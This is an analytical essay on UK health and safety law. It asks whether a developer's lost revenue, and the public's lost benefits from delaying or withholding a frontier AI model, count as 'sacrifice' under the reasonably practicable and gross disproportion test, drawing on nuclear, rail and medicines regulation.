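# Do the benefits lost by delaying or withholding an AI model count as costs under the UK "gross disproportion" test?

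## The reasonably practicable test and how it reaches AI models

Health and safety law in the United Kingdom rarely specifies which precautions an employer must take. Instead, it requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawyers shorten this to SFAIRP, and engineers usually call it ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard appears throughout the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and in many of the regulations under it. The duty-holder, meaning the person or company that owes the duty, must compare the risk that each further precaution would remove with the "sacrifice" it would require in money, time or trouble. The duty-holder may decline the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to that risk.

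Courts and regulators developed this test for mines, factories and power stations. Some safety researchers now propose it for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. For these models, the precaution may be to release the model later (delay), to release it only to some users or without some of its abilities (restricted release), or never to release it (withholding). These precautions need little equipment. The main loss is what the model would have brought if people could use it, such as sales for the developer and perhaps treatments or discoveries for others. Whether such losses count as part of the sacrifice depends first on how the test compares sacrifice with risk.

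### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test took its present form after a mass of material fell from the side of an underground roadway at Marine Colliery and killed Joseph Edwards, a timberman who was walking along it. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind with what surrounds it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the advice body CASCAIDr, this duty was absolute, and the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

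According to the encyclopaedia entry *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board argued that the walls had been very strong and that nothing had pointed to a hidden defect. It also argued that if this roadway needed lining, so did every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1949 because the case concerned only the roadways that needed support, and more than half of the existing roads already had it. The Board's officials had never considered whether to support this one. The Board bore the burden of proof and had no comparison of cost and risk to offer, so it lost without the court having to calculate either.

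Lord Justice Asquith's words in that case became the standard definition. He said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, because the risk is insignificant beside it, has met the burden. Asquith added that the owner must weigh them before the accident.

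The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, bases its advice to inspectors on this passage. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* presumes that the duty-holder will take the measure, and distinguishes this from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is justified only if its benefits outweigh its costs. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. The duty-holder's wealth is irrelevant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the duty at nuclear sites, tells its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) to disregard whether a duty-holder can afford a measure and to hold all duty-holders to the same standard, whatever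 their size.

### The test as a formula

When a case is too close for common sense, HSE suggests converting both scales into money. The duty-holder must then take a measure unless

cost > disproportion factor × reduction in probability × harm

The cost is the sacrifice. The reduction in probability is how much the measure lowers the chance of the accident, and the harm is the accident's consequences, valued in pounds. The disproportion factor is how many times larger than the safety benefit the cost must be before the disproportion counts as gross. A factor of 1 makes the formula an ordinary cost-benefit test, and a higher factor gives more weight to safety.

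In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE counts the duty-holder's costs net of any savings from the measure. It counts as harm not only deaths and injuries but also the evacuations, food bans and land-use restrictions that would follow an accident. ONR adds clean-up and other socio-economic damage beyond the site. HSE discounts costs at 3.5 per cent a year, but health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. A death prevented in ten years' time is therefore discounted less than money spent then.

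The factors in use come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. He suggested about 2 for members of the public where the risk was low and about 10 where it was higher. These remain rules of thumb. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account.

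A more recent account of practice gives a different factor for low risks. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce that the Prime Minister set up to reform nuclear regulation, describes a factor of 10 for an installation at the upper of two risk limits and a factor of 1 at the lower. On this account, the test no longer favours safety at the lower limit.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a £1 million measure would cut the chance of HSE's explosion over the life of a plant from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.0009. At a round £2 million for each of 150 deaths, the harm is £300 million. Multiplying that by the reduction in probability gives £270,000.

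| Disproportion factor | Where it applies | Most that the duty-holder must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower nuclear risk limit (Fingleton) | £270,000 |
| 2 | Low risks to the public (Sizewell B) | £540,000 |
| 3 | Risks to workers, highest figure (Sizewell B) | £810,000 |
| 10 | Higher risks to the public (Sizewell B); upper nuclear risk limit (Fingleton) | £2.7 million |

The duty-holder would have to take the £1 million measure at a disproportion factor of 10, but not at 1, 2 or 3. HSE's "obviously proportionate" example therefore assumes, without stating it, that the explosion is reasonably likely or that the measure does a great deal to prevent it.

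HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument. ONR calls the test primarily qualitative and tells inspectors to look for answers to two questions: what more could the duty-holder do, and why should it not do it? Fingleton found that a large majority of duty-holders' assessments in the nuclear industry rest on qualitative argument, and he blamed this for disproportionate decisions by both companies and regulators.

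### Three regions of risk

The size of the factor depends on the size of the initial risk, which British regulators classify using a second scheme, the tolerability of risk. HSE set out the scheme for nuclear power stations and extended it to other hazards in 2001. It divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is too high for nearly anyone to live with for long, even people in dangerous trades such as deep-sea fishing. A broadly acceptable risk is an everyday one, such as crossing the road. The tolerable region lies between these two, and covers risks that society tolerates, in ONR's paraphrase of HSE, "so as to secure certain benefits".

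*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the boundaries for the public around a nuclear plant as a chance of death of 1 in 10,000 a year, above which the risk is unacceptable, and 1 in a million a year, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR turns the regions into nine pairs of targets, each with a Basic Safety Level at the top and a Basic Safety Objective at the bottom. Fingleton attaches a factor of 10 to the Basic Safety Level and a factor of 1 to the Basic Safety Objective.

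His report also shows how a boundary becomes an engineering target. The standard model of radiation harm puts the added risk of death at 5 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. A one-in-a-million annual risk of death therefore corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, which is ONR's objective for people living off the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. Fingleton concludes that the objective is far below what should count as "broadly acceptable", and that companies spend heavily pursuing it because regulators call it an objective.

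ONR states explicitly that a duty-holder must reduce a risk so far as is reasonably practicable, whichever region the risk falls in. A company that has done this may still run an unacceptable risk, in which case the regulator can consider closing the plant. A company can also breach the duty by neglecting a cheap precaution when its risk is broadly acceptable, although ONR would rarely pursue it. The regulator uses the regions mainly to decide where to look and how heavily to weight the comparison of cost and risk in favour of safety.

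### The dispute over "gross"

The word "gross" appears in Asquith's judgment but not in the statute. The UK Supreme Court considered the test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), which concerned knitting workers who had lost hearing to factory noise before 1990. One issue was their employers' liability under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, to which reasonable practicability was a defence. Lord Mance, giving the leading judgment for a three-to-two majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on wording that simply requires the employer to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

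Lawyers disagree about what this changed. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* treats the decision as settling that the employer must still show a disproportion between the risk and the measures, but that it need not be gross. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, also gives the remark weight. His law firm, Burges Salmon, had pressed the nuclear taskforce to drop "gross" and has an interest in that reading. Fingleton reports only that some think the remark is binding and others do not, and he finds the case law inconsistent because some early judgments referred to disproportion without "gross". ONR's October 2025 guide still applies gross disproportion, citing *Edwards* and later rulings.

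The majority's reasoning gives a basis for doubting that the remark binds later courts. According to the *Solicitors Journal*, a worker first had to prove that the workplace was foreseeably unsafe by the standards of the day. If a claim fails at that stage, the court does not need to consider the defence of reasonable practicability, and later courts need not follow a judge's comments on a point that did not affect the result. The cautious reading is therefore better until a court rules directly, although Lord Mance's view would carry great weight in such a case. In the invented example, the £1 million measure costs 3.7 times its safety benefit, so an employer who must show only ordinary disproportion could probably refuse it, whatever the size of the risk. All five justices did agree that the employer has to prove the defence, which favours claimants.

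### Proposals for frontier AI

The test has reached AI mainly through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed, each after a disaster. The paper acknowledges that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, but still extends the method to frontier models. It calls for a proportionate approach in which safety does not come at an unjustified expense to other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. This is a broader notion of cost than money, time or trouble, but the paper assigns no weights to these values.

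Another group at the University of York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), makes the most direct proposal in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on tests at the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe, they point out, because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and they want the same for models. They use ALARP to address the problem that if a release carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm looks infinite and no release could ever pass. Under ALARP, they write, a developer might still deploy the model once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

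The formula as written does not support this. If the harm is infinite, the right-hand side is also infinite for any reduction in probability above zero, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP yields a decision only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or used judgment instead of the arithmetic. Feakins and colleagues also leave open what costs the developer may count, and that is the main question for a delayed release.

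Other writers raise the question of cost without settling it. Koessler and colleagues list ALARP among several ways of deciding that a risk is acceptable. They prefer risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm and would help to set the capability thresholds that companies already use. They say that anyone who sets a threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how far to take the cost of mitigation into account. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the principle to neural networks and other opaque models in safety-critical engineering, includes "downstream benefits" in its measure of risk, which a traditional assessment would leave out. It also describes the ALARP threshold as disproportion rather than gross disproportion. An earlier paper, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), recommended ALARP to the European Union as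 a middle way between two stricter drafts, one of which would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible".

Current industry practice differs from an ALARP assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger set safeguards) and on marginal risk (the difference a model makes compared with some baseline). Developers choose different baselines. The paper criticises capability thresholds because they are no longer tied to concrete scenarios of harm, which makes any given safeguard hard to justify or calibrate. An ALARP assessment would need those scenarios, because two of the formula's terms are the probability and the size of a specific harm.

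Applying the test to an AI model would also require a disproportion factor. In the nuclear industry, the factor depends on where a risk falls between two published limits, but Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of that kind. Most ordinary cases are settled by established good practice, which an AI developer could not rely on. Where a new technology has none, HSE expects the duty-holder to work from first principles, still presuming that the measure should be adopted. HSE also warns inspectors against treating a strict control as reasonably practicable merely because a few employers have adopted it, so one laboratory's decision to withhold a model would not by itself oblige its rivals to do the same.

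Feakins and colleagues observe that frontier AI, unlike other industries, lacks well-established regulations and standards from which to derive safety requirements. However, the 1974 Act covers every employer in Great Britain, and its duty extends to people outside the workforce whom the employer's activities put at risk. A lawyer could argue that the Act already applies to a British developer whose model helps someone to cause injury, but that is far from a settled rule about releasing models. Unless a statute or bill has changed the position by December 2026, the question is how the standard would apply to model release if Parliament or a regulator adopted it.

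### Four losses

In that case the developer would be the duty-holder, and the measure would be delaying, restricting or withholding the model's release. The sacrifice could include four different losses.

The first is the developer's income from the subscriptions and usage fees that the model would have earned. A delay may only defer this income, whereas withholding the model gives it up. But even a delay may do lasting damage to the developer's market position, because customers and investors who leave for a rival may not come back. Koessler and colleagues mention that companies weigh, among other things, how likely a competitor is to release a similar model soon.

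Benefits to users and patients are the gains that people outside the company would have had from the model. Habli and colleagues cite OECD reports that AI could extend health services to people who live hours from the nearest facility. If a delay deprives a patient of such a service, that loss does not appear in the developer's accounts. National advantage is the economic or military standing of the country where the developer works, relative to its competitors. When a British regulator assesses an American company, it is not obvious which country's advantage should count.

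Lost income and market position are losses to the duty-holder. The other two losses fall on people who owe no duty and take no part in the decision, but cost is the only term in the formula that could cover any of these losses.

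## The view that an activity's benefits do not count

On the strictest view, "cost" covers only the burden a precaution places on the duty-holder. It excludes the activity's value to customers, patients or the country, even when the precaution would reduce that value. People who hold this view can still think these benefits are important. They want government to weigh them in a separate decision about whether the activity should go ahead at all, rather than have a company weigh them again when deciding how safe to be.

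### What regulators have written

HSE set out this division in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the tolerability scheme beyond nuclear power. People sometimes press HSE to intervene in disputes where safety is a minor issue and the main complaint is that one group gains while another loses, as when a new airport lowers the price of nearby houses. In such cases HSE may look only at whether the precautions are adequate. It leaves wider questions, such as "whether the activity should be entertained in the first place", to the political and democratic system. HSE gives the example of nuclear power, where it considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to decide whether the benefits justified the risks.

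Two railway examples in the same document illustrate this reasoning. When HSE considers whether an operator should invest in safety, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for government. An operator that raises its fares also does not have to consider whether some passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous, because it controls only one of the many things that influence their choice. HSE adds that government could properly consider this effect.

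ONR's October 2025 guide is more explicit. It lists "defence of the realm", "the need for decarbonisation" and "keeping the lights on" as national factors that ONR has neither the authority nor the capability to judge. ONR calls this its current understanding of what it can lawfully do. That passage covers only what the regulator may weigh, so a duty-holder might still try to argue the point in its own safety case. But the guide also rules out any sacrifice that falls outside the duty-holder's undertaking. If two companies run neighbouring nuclear sites, the first cannot justify refusing a precaution by counting what the second spends on controlling the resulting risk. Sacrifices at the two sites can be combined only if both sites belong to the same legal entity. Patients and electricity customers are further from the undertaking than a neighbouring reactor is, so their losses would presumably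 be excluded too.

Companies had been putting national benefits into their safety cases under names such as "holistic ALARP" and "programme ALARP". ONR addressed this practice in an earlier framework document, *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). ONR accepts that a company may need to operate in a particular way to protect national security or maintain the electricity supply, but says that many of these factors lie outside the 1974 Act and so "ought not to feature in an ALARP case".

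ONR does allow some flexibility after its inspectors have judged whether the duty-holder has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the duty-holder has fallen short, the inspectors consider "strategic factors", which include government policy, the effect on other duty-holders and the chance that delaying work at one site will raise the risk at another. ONR may let the activity proceed if refusing permission would be disproportionate. This makes enforcement more lenient but leaves the test unchanged, so the duty-holder has still failed to meet its duty. ONR does not consider the national factors at either stage, although the government plans to legislate for a secondary mandate on growth, energy and national security, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

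HSE takes a broader view when it writes rules than when it judges a company. A duty-holder's assessment covers only the conduct of its own undertaking, whereas HSE says its own assessments can also examine a proposed rule's effect on society. The costs can include lost convenience and "a reduction in choice for consumers and businesses" if the rule bans a product. When HSE set exposure limits for toxic substances, for example, one committee considered the scientific evidence and another considered socio-economic factors.

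Even in rule-making, however, HSE has no settled way of treating wider benefits. Under its appendix on costs, HSE should count those that duty-holders cannot avoid, including lost productivity, and it expects these usually to equal the financial cost to the duty-holder. Lost consumer choice is hard to fit into that category. Opponents of the strict view could cite the preface, which describes the public as more aware of the need to balance safety measures against "the costs arising or benefits forgone when the measures are introduced". But HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and it warned companies that wished to copy its method to remember the difference in context.

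The strict view fairly describes how the two regulators now judge duty-holders. It has less support from the courts, which have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count. Asquith's "money, time or trouble" most naturally describes what the mine owner would spend, but nobody in *Edwards* argued that the country needed the coal.

### Reasons for leaving the benefits out

If benefits counted, a company with a valuable product could expose people to more risk than a company with an ordinary one. Suppose a paint factory and a factory making a cancer drug store the same explosive chemical, each with 150 people nearby. Either could cut the chance of a fatal explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 by closing for a month to replace its valves, which would cost the company £1 million. The safety benefit is £270,000, as in the earlier example, so a disproportion factor of 10 sets the limit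 on costs at £2.7 million. Patients would also lose health valued at £5 million during a month without the drug.

| | Paint factory | Drug factory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | £1 million | £1 million |
| Loss to the public | None | £5 million |
| Most that the company must sacrifice | £2.7 million | £2.7 million |
| Must it act if only its own cost counts? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it act if the public's loss counts too? | Yes | No |

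On the last line, workers and neighbours at the drug factory face ten times the risk of those at the paint factory, only because of what their factory makes. Under the strict view, a worker's protection should not depend on the worth of the product. HSE already applies a similar principle when it disregards a company's wealth.

The patients still suffer a loss, but a defender of the strict view would say that ministers can import the drug, stockpile it beforehand or ask the regulator to postpone the closure, and that the factory's managers are badly placed to choose between these options. ONR also does not apply the principle strictly in practice. It lets a power station count the profit it loses during an outage, which gives a profitable station some advantage over an unprofitable one.

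Another reason is fairness. HSE observed in 2001 that people are more averse to hazards whose risks and benefits fall on different groups, and more likely to demand strict regulation of them. Its examples include the siting of a chemical plant or a waste disposal facility, and it also mentions toxic waste that threatens later generations. If a company could set its customers' gains against its neighbours' safety, the customers' gains would usually outweigh it because there are more customers than neighbours. A million customers who each lost £2 worth of convenience would add £2 million to the paint factory's own £1 million sacrifice, and the £3 million total would be enough to excuse the factory from replacing the valves.

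This argument shows that an unweighted total is unfair, not that the benefits should count for nothing. The test already involves trade-offs between different people, since it compares a company's money with its neighbours' lives. HSE deals with the worst unfairness by setting an upper limit on individual risk, based on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection. Below that limit, it allows costs to count, with a bias towards safety. A higher disproportion factor might protect the neighbours well enough without excluding the customers' benefits.

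The people who benefit and the people who bear the risk may also overlap more for AI than for a chemical plant. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, patients waiting for a treatment the model might discover would be among those in danger. So would many people with no access to the model.

Regulators also doubt their own ability to value national benefits. A nuclear inspector can judge whether a valve will hold, but to judge what a reactor contributes to national security, the inspector would need information that ONR does not have and would have to compare the reactor with other ways of spending public money. The duty-holder is even less suited to making the estimate, because it gains from a high one. But it bears the burden of proof, so it would supply the figure, and an inspector with no expertise in the matter would have to check it.

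This is a good reason for the present arrangement, but Parliament could change the facts it depends on by passing a statute that gives a safety regulator a wider mandate and money to hire economists. The argument is about who should weigh the benefits and has little bearing on whether they matter.

### The double-counting argument

The most distinctive argument for the strict view starts from the meaning of tolerability. HSE says that people tolerate a risk to secure benefits such as employment, cheaper production, personal convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water. It appealed to benefits even when defending the lower boundary of the tolerable region, an annual risk of death of one in a million. HSE noted that electricity carries roughly that risk and kills a number of people every year, but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines.

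On this account, society already considered the activity's benefits when it tolerated the risk at all. A company that cites those benefits again to refuse a precaution counts them twice, first to justify imposing the risk and then to justify not reducing it.

Some simple algebra shows how far the argument reaches. Let B be the total benefit of an activity and R the harm expected from it, both in pounds. A precaution costs the company C, removes an amount r of the expected harm, and reduces the benefit by b. The net value of the activity is then

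without the precaution: B − R

with the precaution: (B − b) − (R − r) − C

Leaving aside any disproportion factor, the precaution is worthwhile when the second line exceeds the first, which is when r > C + b. The total benefit B cancels out, so the double-counting argument is right about total benefits. A reactor operator cannot refuse to fit a filter on the ground that Britain needs electricity, because Britain will get the electricity with or without the filter.

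The lost part of the benefit, b, has not cancelled out. If fitting the filter stops the reactor for a month, the country loses a month's electricity. Nobody subtracted that loss when deciding that nuclear power was worth its risks, so counting it now would not be double counting. The distinction hardly matters for most engineering precautions, because b is small, but b is the main thing at stake when the precaution is to delay an AI model.

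A supporter of the strict view has a partial answer. HSE says that people tolerate these risks in the expectation that companies will keep them as low as reasonably practicable. The supporter can infer that society agreed to the activity's benefits minus whatever reasonable precautions take away, and so had already accepted the lost month. This is plausible for routine maintenance, which anyone who approves a power station can foresee. It is less plausible for a large loss that nobody considered, because the supporter must then assume that the precaution causing the loss was reasonable, which is the point in dispute.

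### How government weighs the benefits of radiation

The strict view is easiest to defend where a separate decision about benefits really takes place. Radiation protection is the best example. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of specialists whose recommendations shape radiation law around the world, bases its system on three principles:

- Justification: a new use of radiation must do more good than harm overall.
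- Optimisation: those responsible must keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable.
- Dose limitation: no worker or member of the public may receive more than a fixed dose from regulated sources, however useful the activity. In Britain the limits are 20 millisieverts a year for most adult radiation workers and 1 millisievert for members of the public.

Government weighs the national benefits under the first principle. The reasonably practicable test belongs to the second, optimisation, and ONR treats "as low as reasonably achievable" as meaning essentially the same thing. This does not fully match the strict view, because the ICRP's wording of optimisation refers to economic and societal factors. The international system requires an early decision about benefits but does not clearly forbid considering them later.

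Britain put the first principle into law with *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004). Originally, a practice's "economic, social or other benefits" had to justify it in relation to the harm it might do to health. Since amendments in 2018, the individual or societal benefit must outweigh that harm. BEIS (2019), the former Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, explains the procedure in guidance of the same title.

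The process begins when someone applies for a decision on a new "class or type of practice", meaning one that nobody lawfully carried out in the UK before 6 February 2018. The applicant must supply an appraisal of the practice's benefits and detriments, covering economic, social, environmental and safety effects, waste and decommissioning, and, where relevant, strategic or medical effects. The applicant does not have to compare the practice with other ways of achieving the same benefits. BEIS advises applying before spending significant sums.

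A government minister then acts as the "Justifying Authority". The regulations require this minister to be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice, so if the energy minister is promoting a reactor, another minister has to decide. Officials examine the claimed benefits and may ask independent experts to check them. The minister can order a public inquiry and must consult HSE, ONR and the health, food and environment agencies, so the safety regulators advise on the decision but don't have to make it.

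BEIS admits that the comparison will be subjective in most cases. The benefits may be almost entirely economic and the detriments entirely radiological, and not everyone agrees on how to put a price on radiation doses. The comparison is no more precise than the judgment that the strict view would keep out of safety cases, but it is more accountable. The minister must publish the reasons, and a decision in favour takes effect as secondary legislation, with conditions if necessary.

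Approval alone does not allow anyone to build or operate anything. A reactor developer still needs a site licence, must keep within the dose limits and must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Government can also review an approval when new and important evidence emerges about the practice's effectiveness or consequences, and any member of the public may apply for a review.

Rolls-Royce SMR's small modular reactor recently went through the process. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification*, the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied in July 2024, and a public consultation ran from October to December 2025. The government weighed lower carbon emissions, energy security and jobs against radiological risks to workers and the public. The Environment Secretary, Emma Reynolds, decided in favour in March 2026, as Kraev reported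 in *UK Government Grants Nuclear Justification For Rolls-Royce SMR Design* (2026). A trade body could apply because, as World Nuclear News explains in *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR*, the decision is generic and anyone can rely on it.

In March 2026 the government also published *Building our nuclear nation*, its response to Fingleton's review (UK government, 2026). The government plans to broaden the procedure by making one early determination covering light-water reactors, a type that includes the Rolls-Royce design and most of the world's power reactors. New Energy World reported that the Rolls-Royce decision might be the last of its kind for a light-water reactor.

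A single determination fits the strict view, because government would weigh the benefits once and later safety cases would cover only safety. But BEIS had warned that reactor designs could differ substantially in their benefits and detriments, in which case one decision would be unlikely to cover them all. A single determination for light water reactors is therefore sound only if they are sufficiently alike in these respects.

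### Medicines

In medicines licensing, by contrast, a single specialist regulator weighs both benefits and risks. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency approves a medicine only if its therapeutic benefits outweigh its risks to patients and the public. This weakens the claim that safety regulators cannot judge benefits. They can do so when a statute gives them the task and companies must supply evidence from clinical trials.

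However, the agency considers only effects on health, and the patient who may suffer the side effects is usually the one who stands to get better. It does not consider the manufacturer's revenue or the drug's contribution to economic growth. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises whether the medicine is worth its price to the health service. The factory that makes the drug also remains a workplace under the 1974 Act, and approval of the drug does not reduce the company's duties to the people who work there.

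### Lost cures and lost growth in an AI developer's case

Suppose a developer could delay a model for three months to finish testing its safeguards against biological misuse. Under the strict view, the developer's ALARP argument may include the cost of the tests and the staff who run them, but not the losses to patients who would have received a treatment sooner or to other businesses that would have grown by using the model. On this view, those losses belong in a public decision about whether developers should release models of this kind, and on what conditions.

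If that decision followed the justification procedure, someone would apply on behalf of a class of models, perhaps defined by their capabilities in biology or computer security. The applicant would have to present evidence of the benefits, and officials could ask doctors and economists to test it. A minister responsible for promoting the AI industry could not make the decision. The government would reopen it if the models turned out to be less useful or more dangerous than assumed.

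Some parts of the procedure would not transfer easily. A reactor produces electricity, and its benefits are fairly predictable. Users discover many of a general-purpose model's uses after release, so an early appraisal would involve a lot of guesswork. The Rolls-Royce decision took about 20 months, far longer than AI developers usually leave between models. Government would therefore have to make decisions about broad classes of models, as it plans to do for light water reactors, and would face the problem BEIS identified. Two models with similar test scores might differ considerably in their benefits and dangers.

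The strict view may also leave little to limit the length of a delay. With ordinary precautions, the cost of equipment and labour eventually becomes grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk, and the duty-holder can stop. A delay needs little of either, so if the public's losses do not count, a fortieth month of testing may appear to cost almost as little as the first. Only the developer's own losses, if the law allows them, could then end the delay. In the nuclear industry, the government's earlier public decision that the country should have the activity provides some protection against this result. For AI, the strict view depends heavily on a similar decision.

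### The absence of a decision-maker

Critics of the strict view object that no British minister or regulator has the task of deciding whether a frontier AI model's benefits justify its risks. A nuclear company can leave national benefits out of its safety case because a minister has considered them. If an AI developer leaves out its model's benefits, nobody weighs them, even when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. The double-counting argument also fails here, because nobody else has counted the benefits.

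Supporters reply that the gap justifies creating a public decision but does not entitle the developer to make it. The rule on functional separation supports them. If a minister who merely promotes a reactor is too closely involved to judge its benefits, a company that sells an AI model is even less suitable. ONR also excludes national benefits from an ALARP case because they lie outside the 1974 Act, and the Act's scope does not widen when no other law covers the subject.

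HSE had met a version of this problem by 2001. It noted that people sometimes want it to take the lead because no other government institution has the relevant powers. It still proposed to deal only with health and safety and leave the wider questions to the political system.

A public decision does not always need a permanent procedure either. HSE gave the example of Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations put the surrounding population at risk of a major accident. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers concluded that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE later drew on that judgment when it proposed that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. Ministers could in principle make a similar decision about a particular AI model or class of models before Parliament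 passes any new law.

The reply is convincing about who should not decide, but weaker on what should happen in the meantime. A developer that follows the strict view while waiting for ministers gives the public's losses no weight, and some of those losses will be permanent. The test is meant to err on the side of safety, and supporters may defend the strict view on that ground, but the disproportion factor already provides that bias. Ignoring a loss altogether goes further than multiplying the safety benefit by 10.

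ONR's 2024 framework contains a partial remedy. In it, ONR asks duty-holders to set out any relevant strategic factors explicitly and separately from their ALARP case. An AI developer could likewise publish an estimate of the public benefits that a delay would lose, beside its safety argument but not as part of it. Outsiders could then challenge the figures, and ministers could consider them. The developer would still have to delay if its safety argument required it, unless a public authority decided otherwise.

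## The view that the developer's own losses from a delay count

On a middle view, the sacrifice includes the profit a developer loses by holding back a model to install or test a safeguard. Like the strict view, it leaves out losses to patients, customers and the country. Its supporters argue mainly that the developer is like an electricity company that shuts down a reactor to fit a new valve.

British regulators allow companies to count their own losses from a shutdown. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that the sacrifice can include any cost the duty-holder bears in carrying out the measure, such as the profit lost during a power station outage. The Office of Rail and Road's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016) took the same approach to suspended train services. The regulator has since withdrawn it to avoid confusion with guidance that railway companies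 already used from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body.

The comparison is not exact, because the reactor was earning money before its outage and an unreleased model has never earned any. But ONR's reference to "any costs" is broad enough to cover a late start. A company that opens a new reactor a month late to fit a valve loses a month's profit, just as it would if it closed an old reactor for a month. Neither regulator gives that example, so applying the rule to an unreleased model is an inference. It is easiest to defend when the developer delays release to complete a specific safety task.

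### HSE's rules on costs

The detailed rules are in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft list of points for inspectors to check in a company's analysis. HSE sent it to UKOPA, the association of companies that run onshore pipelines, for comment in September 2004, according to UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004). Rushton (2006), an HSE specialist inspector, listed much the same headings when he summarised the checklist for pipeline operators in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*.

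The main rules still appear to be in use. HSE's online principles for cost-benefit analysis refer inspectors to a separate checklist, and ONR says it follows HSE's guidance, as does the pipeline industry in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). However, HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and has moved the earlier ones to the National Archives. A detail that appears only in the 2004 draft therefore carries less weight than a rule that ONR repeated in October 2025.

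Under these rules, duty-holders may count only the costs they bear themselves, so they may count someone else's loss only if they have to pay for it. ORR gave the example of a railway company that closes a line to install a safety measure. The company may not count the inconvenience to passengers or what they spend on other transport, but it may count any compensation it pays them. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, also compensates train operators for revenue they lose when it closes a line for engineering work, and it may count those payments.

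The same distinction would apply to a business that planned to build a product on a new AI model. If the model arrives late, the developer could count any refund or contractual penalty it owes the business, but not the business's lost sales. That would give developers a reason to promise generous penalties, since larger penalties would raise the apparent cost of a delay. A regulator would have to check whether the terms were normal for the trade.

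A company may count the losses from a shutdown only if it closes the plant "solely for the purpose of putting the measure into place", in the words of HSE's draft. It may not add "gold plating", meaning anything beyond what the safety measure needs. An AI developer would have to leave out any part of a pause spent making the model faster or waiting for more computers.

ONR says that when a safety measure only changes the timing of an outage or extends it, the company should count the additional expense but not the cost of the outage that would have happened anyway. If lost income is a strong reason for refusing a measure, HSE's draft and ORR's guidance also require the company to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the result. An AI developer in this position would have to explain why it could not have tested the safeguard during training or while preparing the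 launch.

Some losses continue after the work is finished. HSE's draft allows a company to count lost production if the measure slows the plant down or if new equipment needs more maintenance. ORR gave the example of slower trains. This rule fits restricted release, because a filter that refuses some paying customers' requests, or makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce, costs the developer money for as long as it stays in place.

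### Savings and the ability to pay

The duty-holder must subtract from the cost of a measure whatever the measure saves it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major industrial hazards, calls the result the "net sacrifice" and gives lower costs of replacing damaged plant as an example of a saving. A safeguard might save an AI developer money by reducing the chance that it has to withdraw a model in an emergency and refund its customers.

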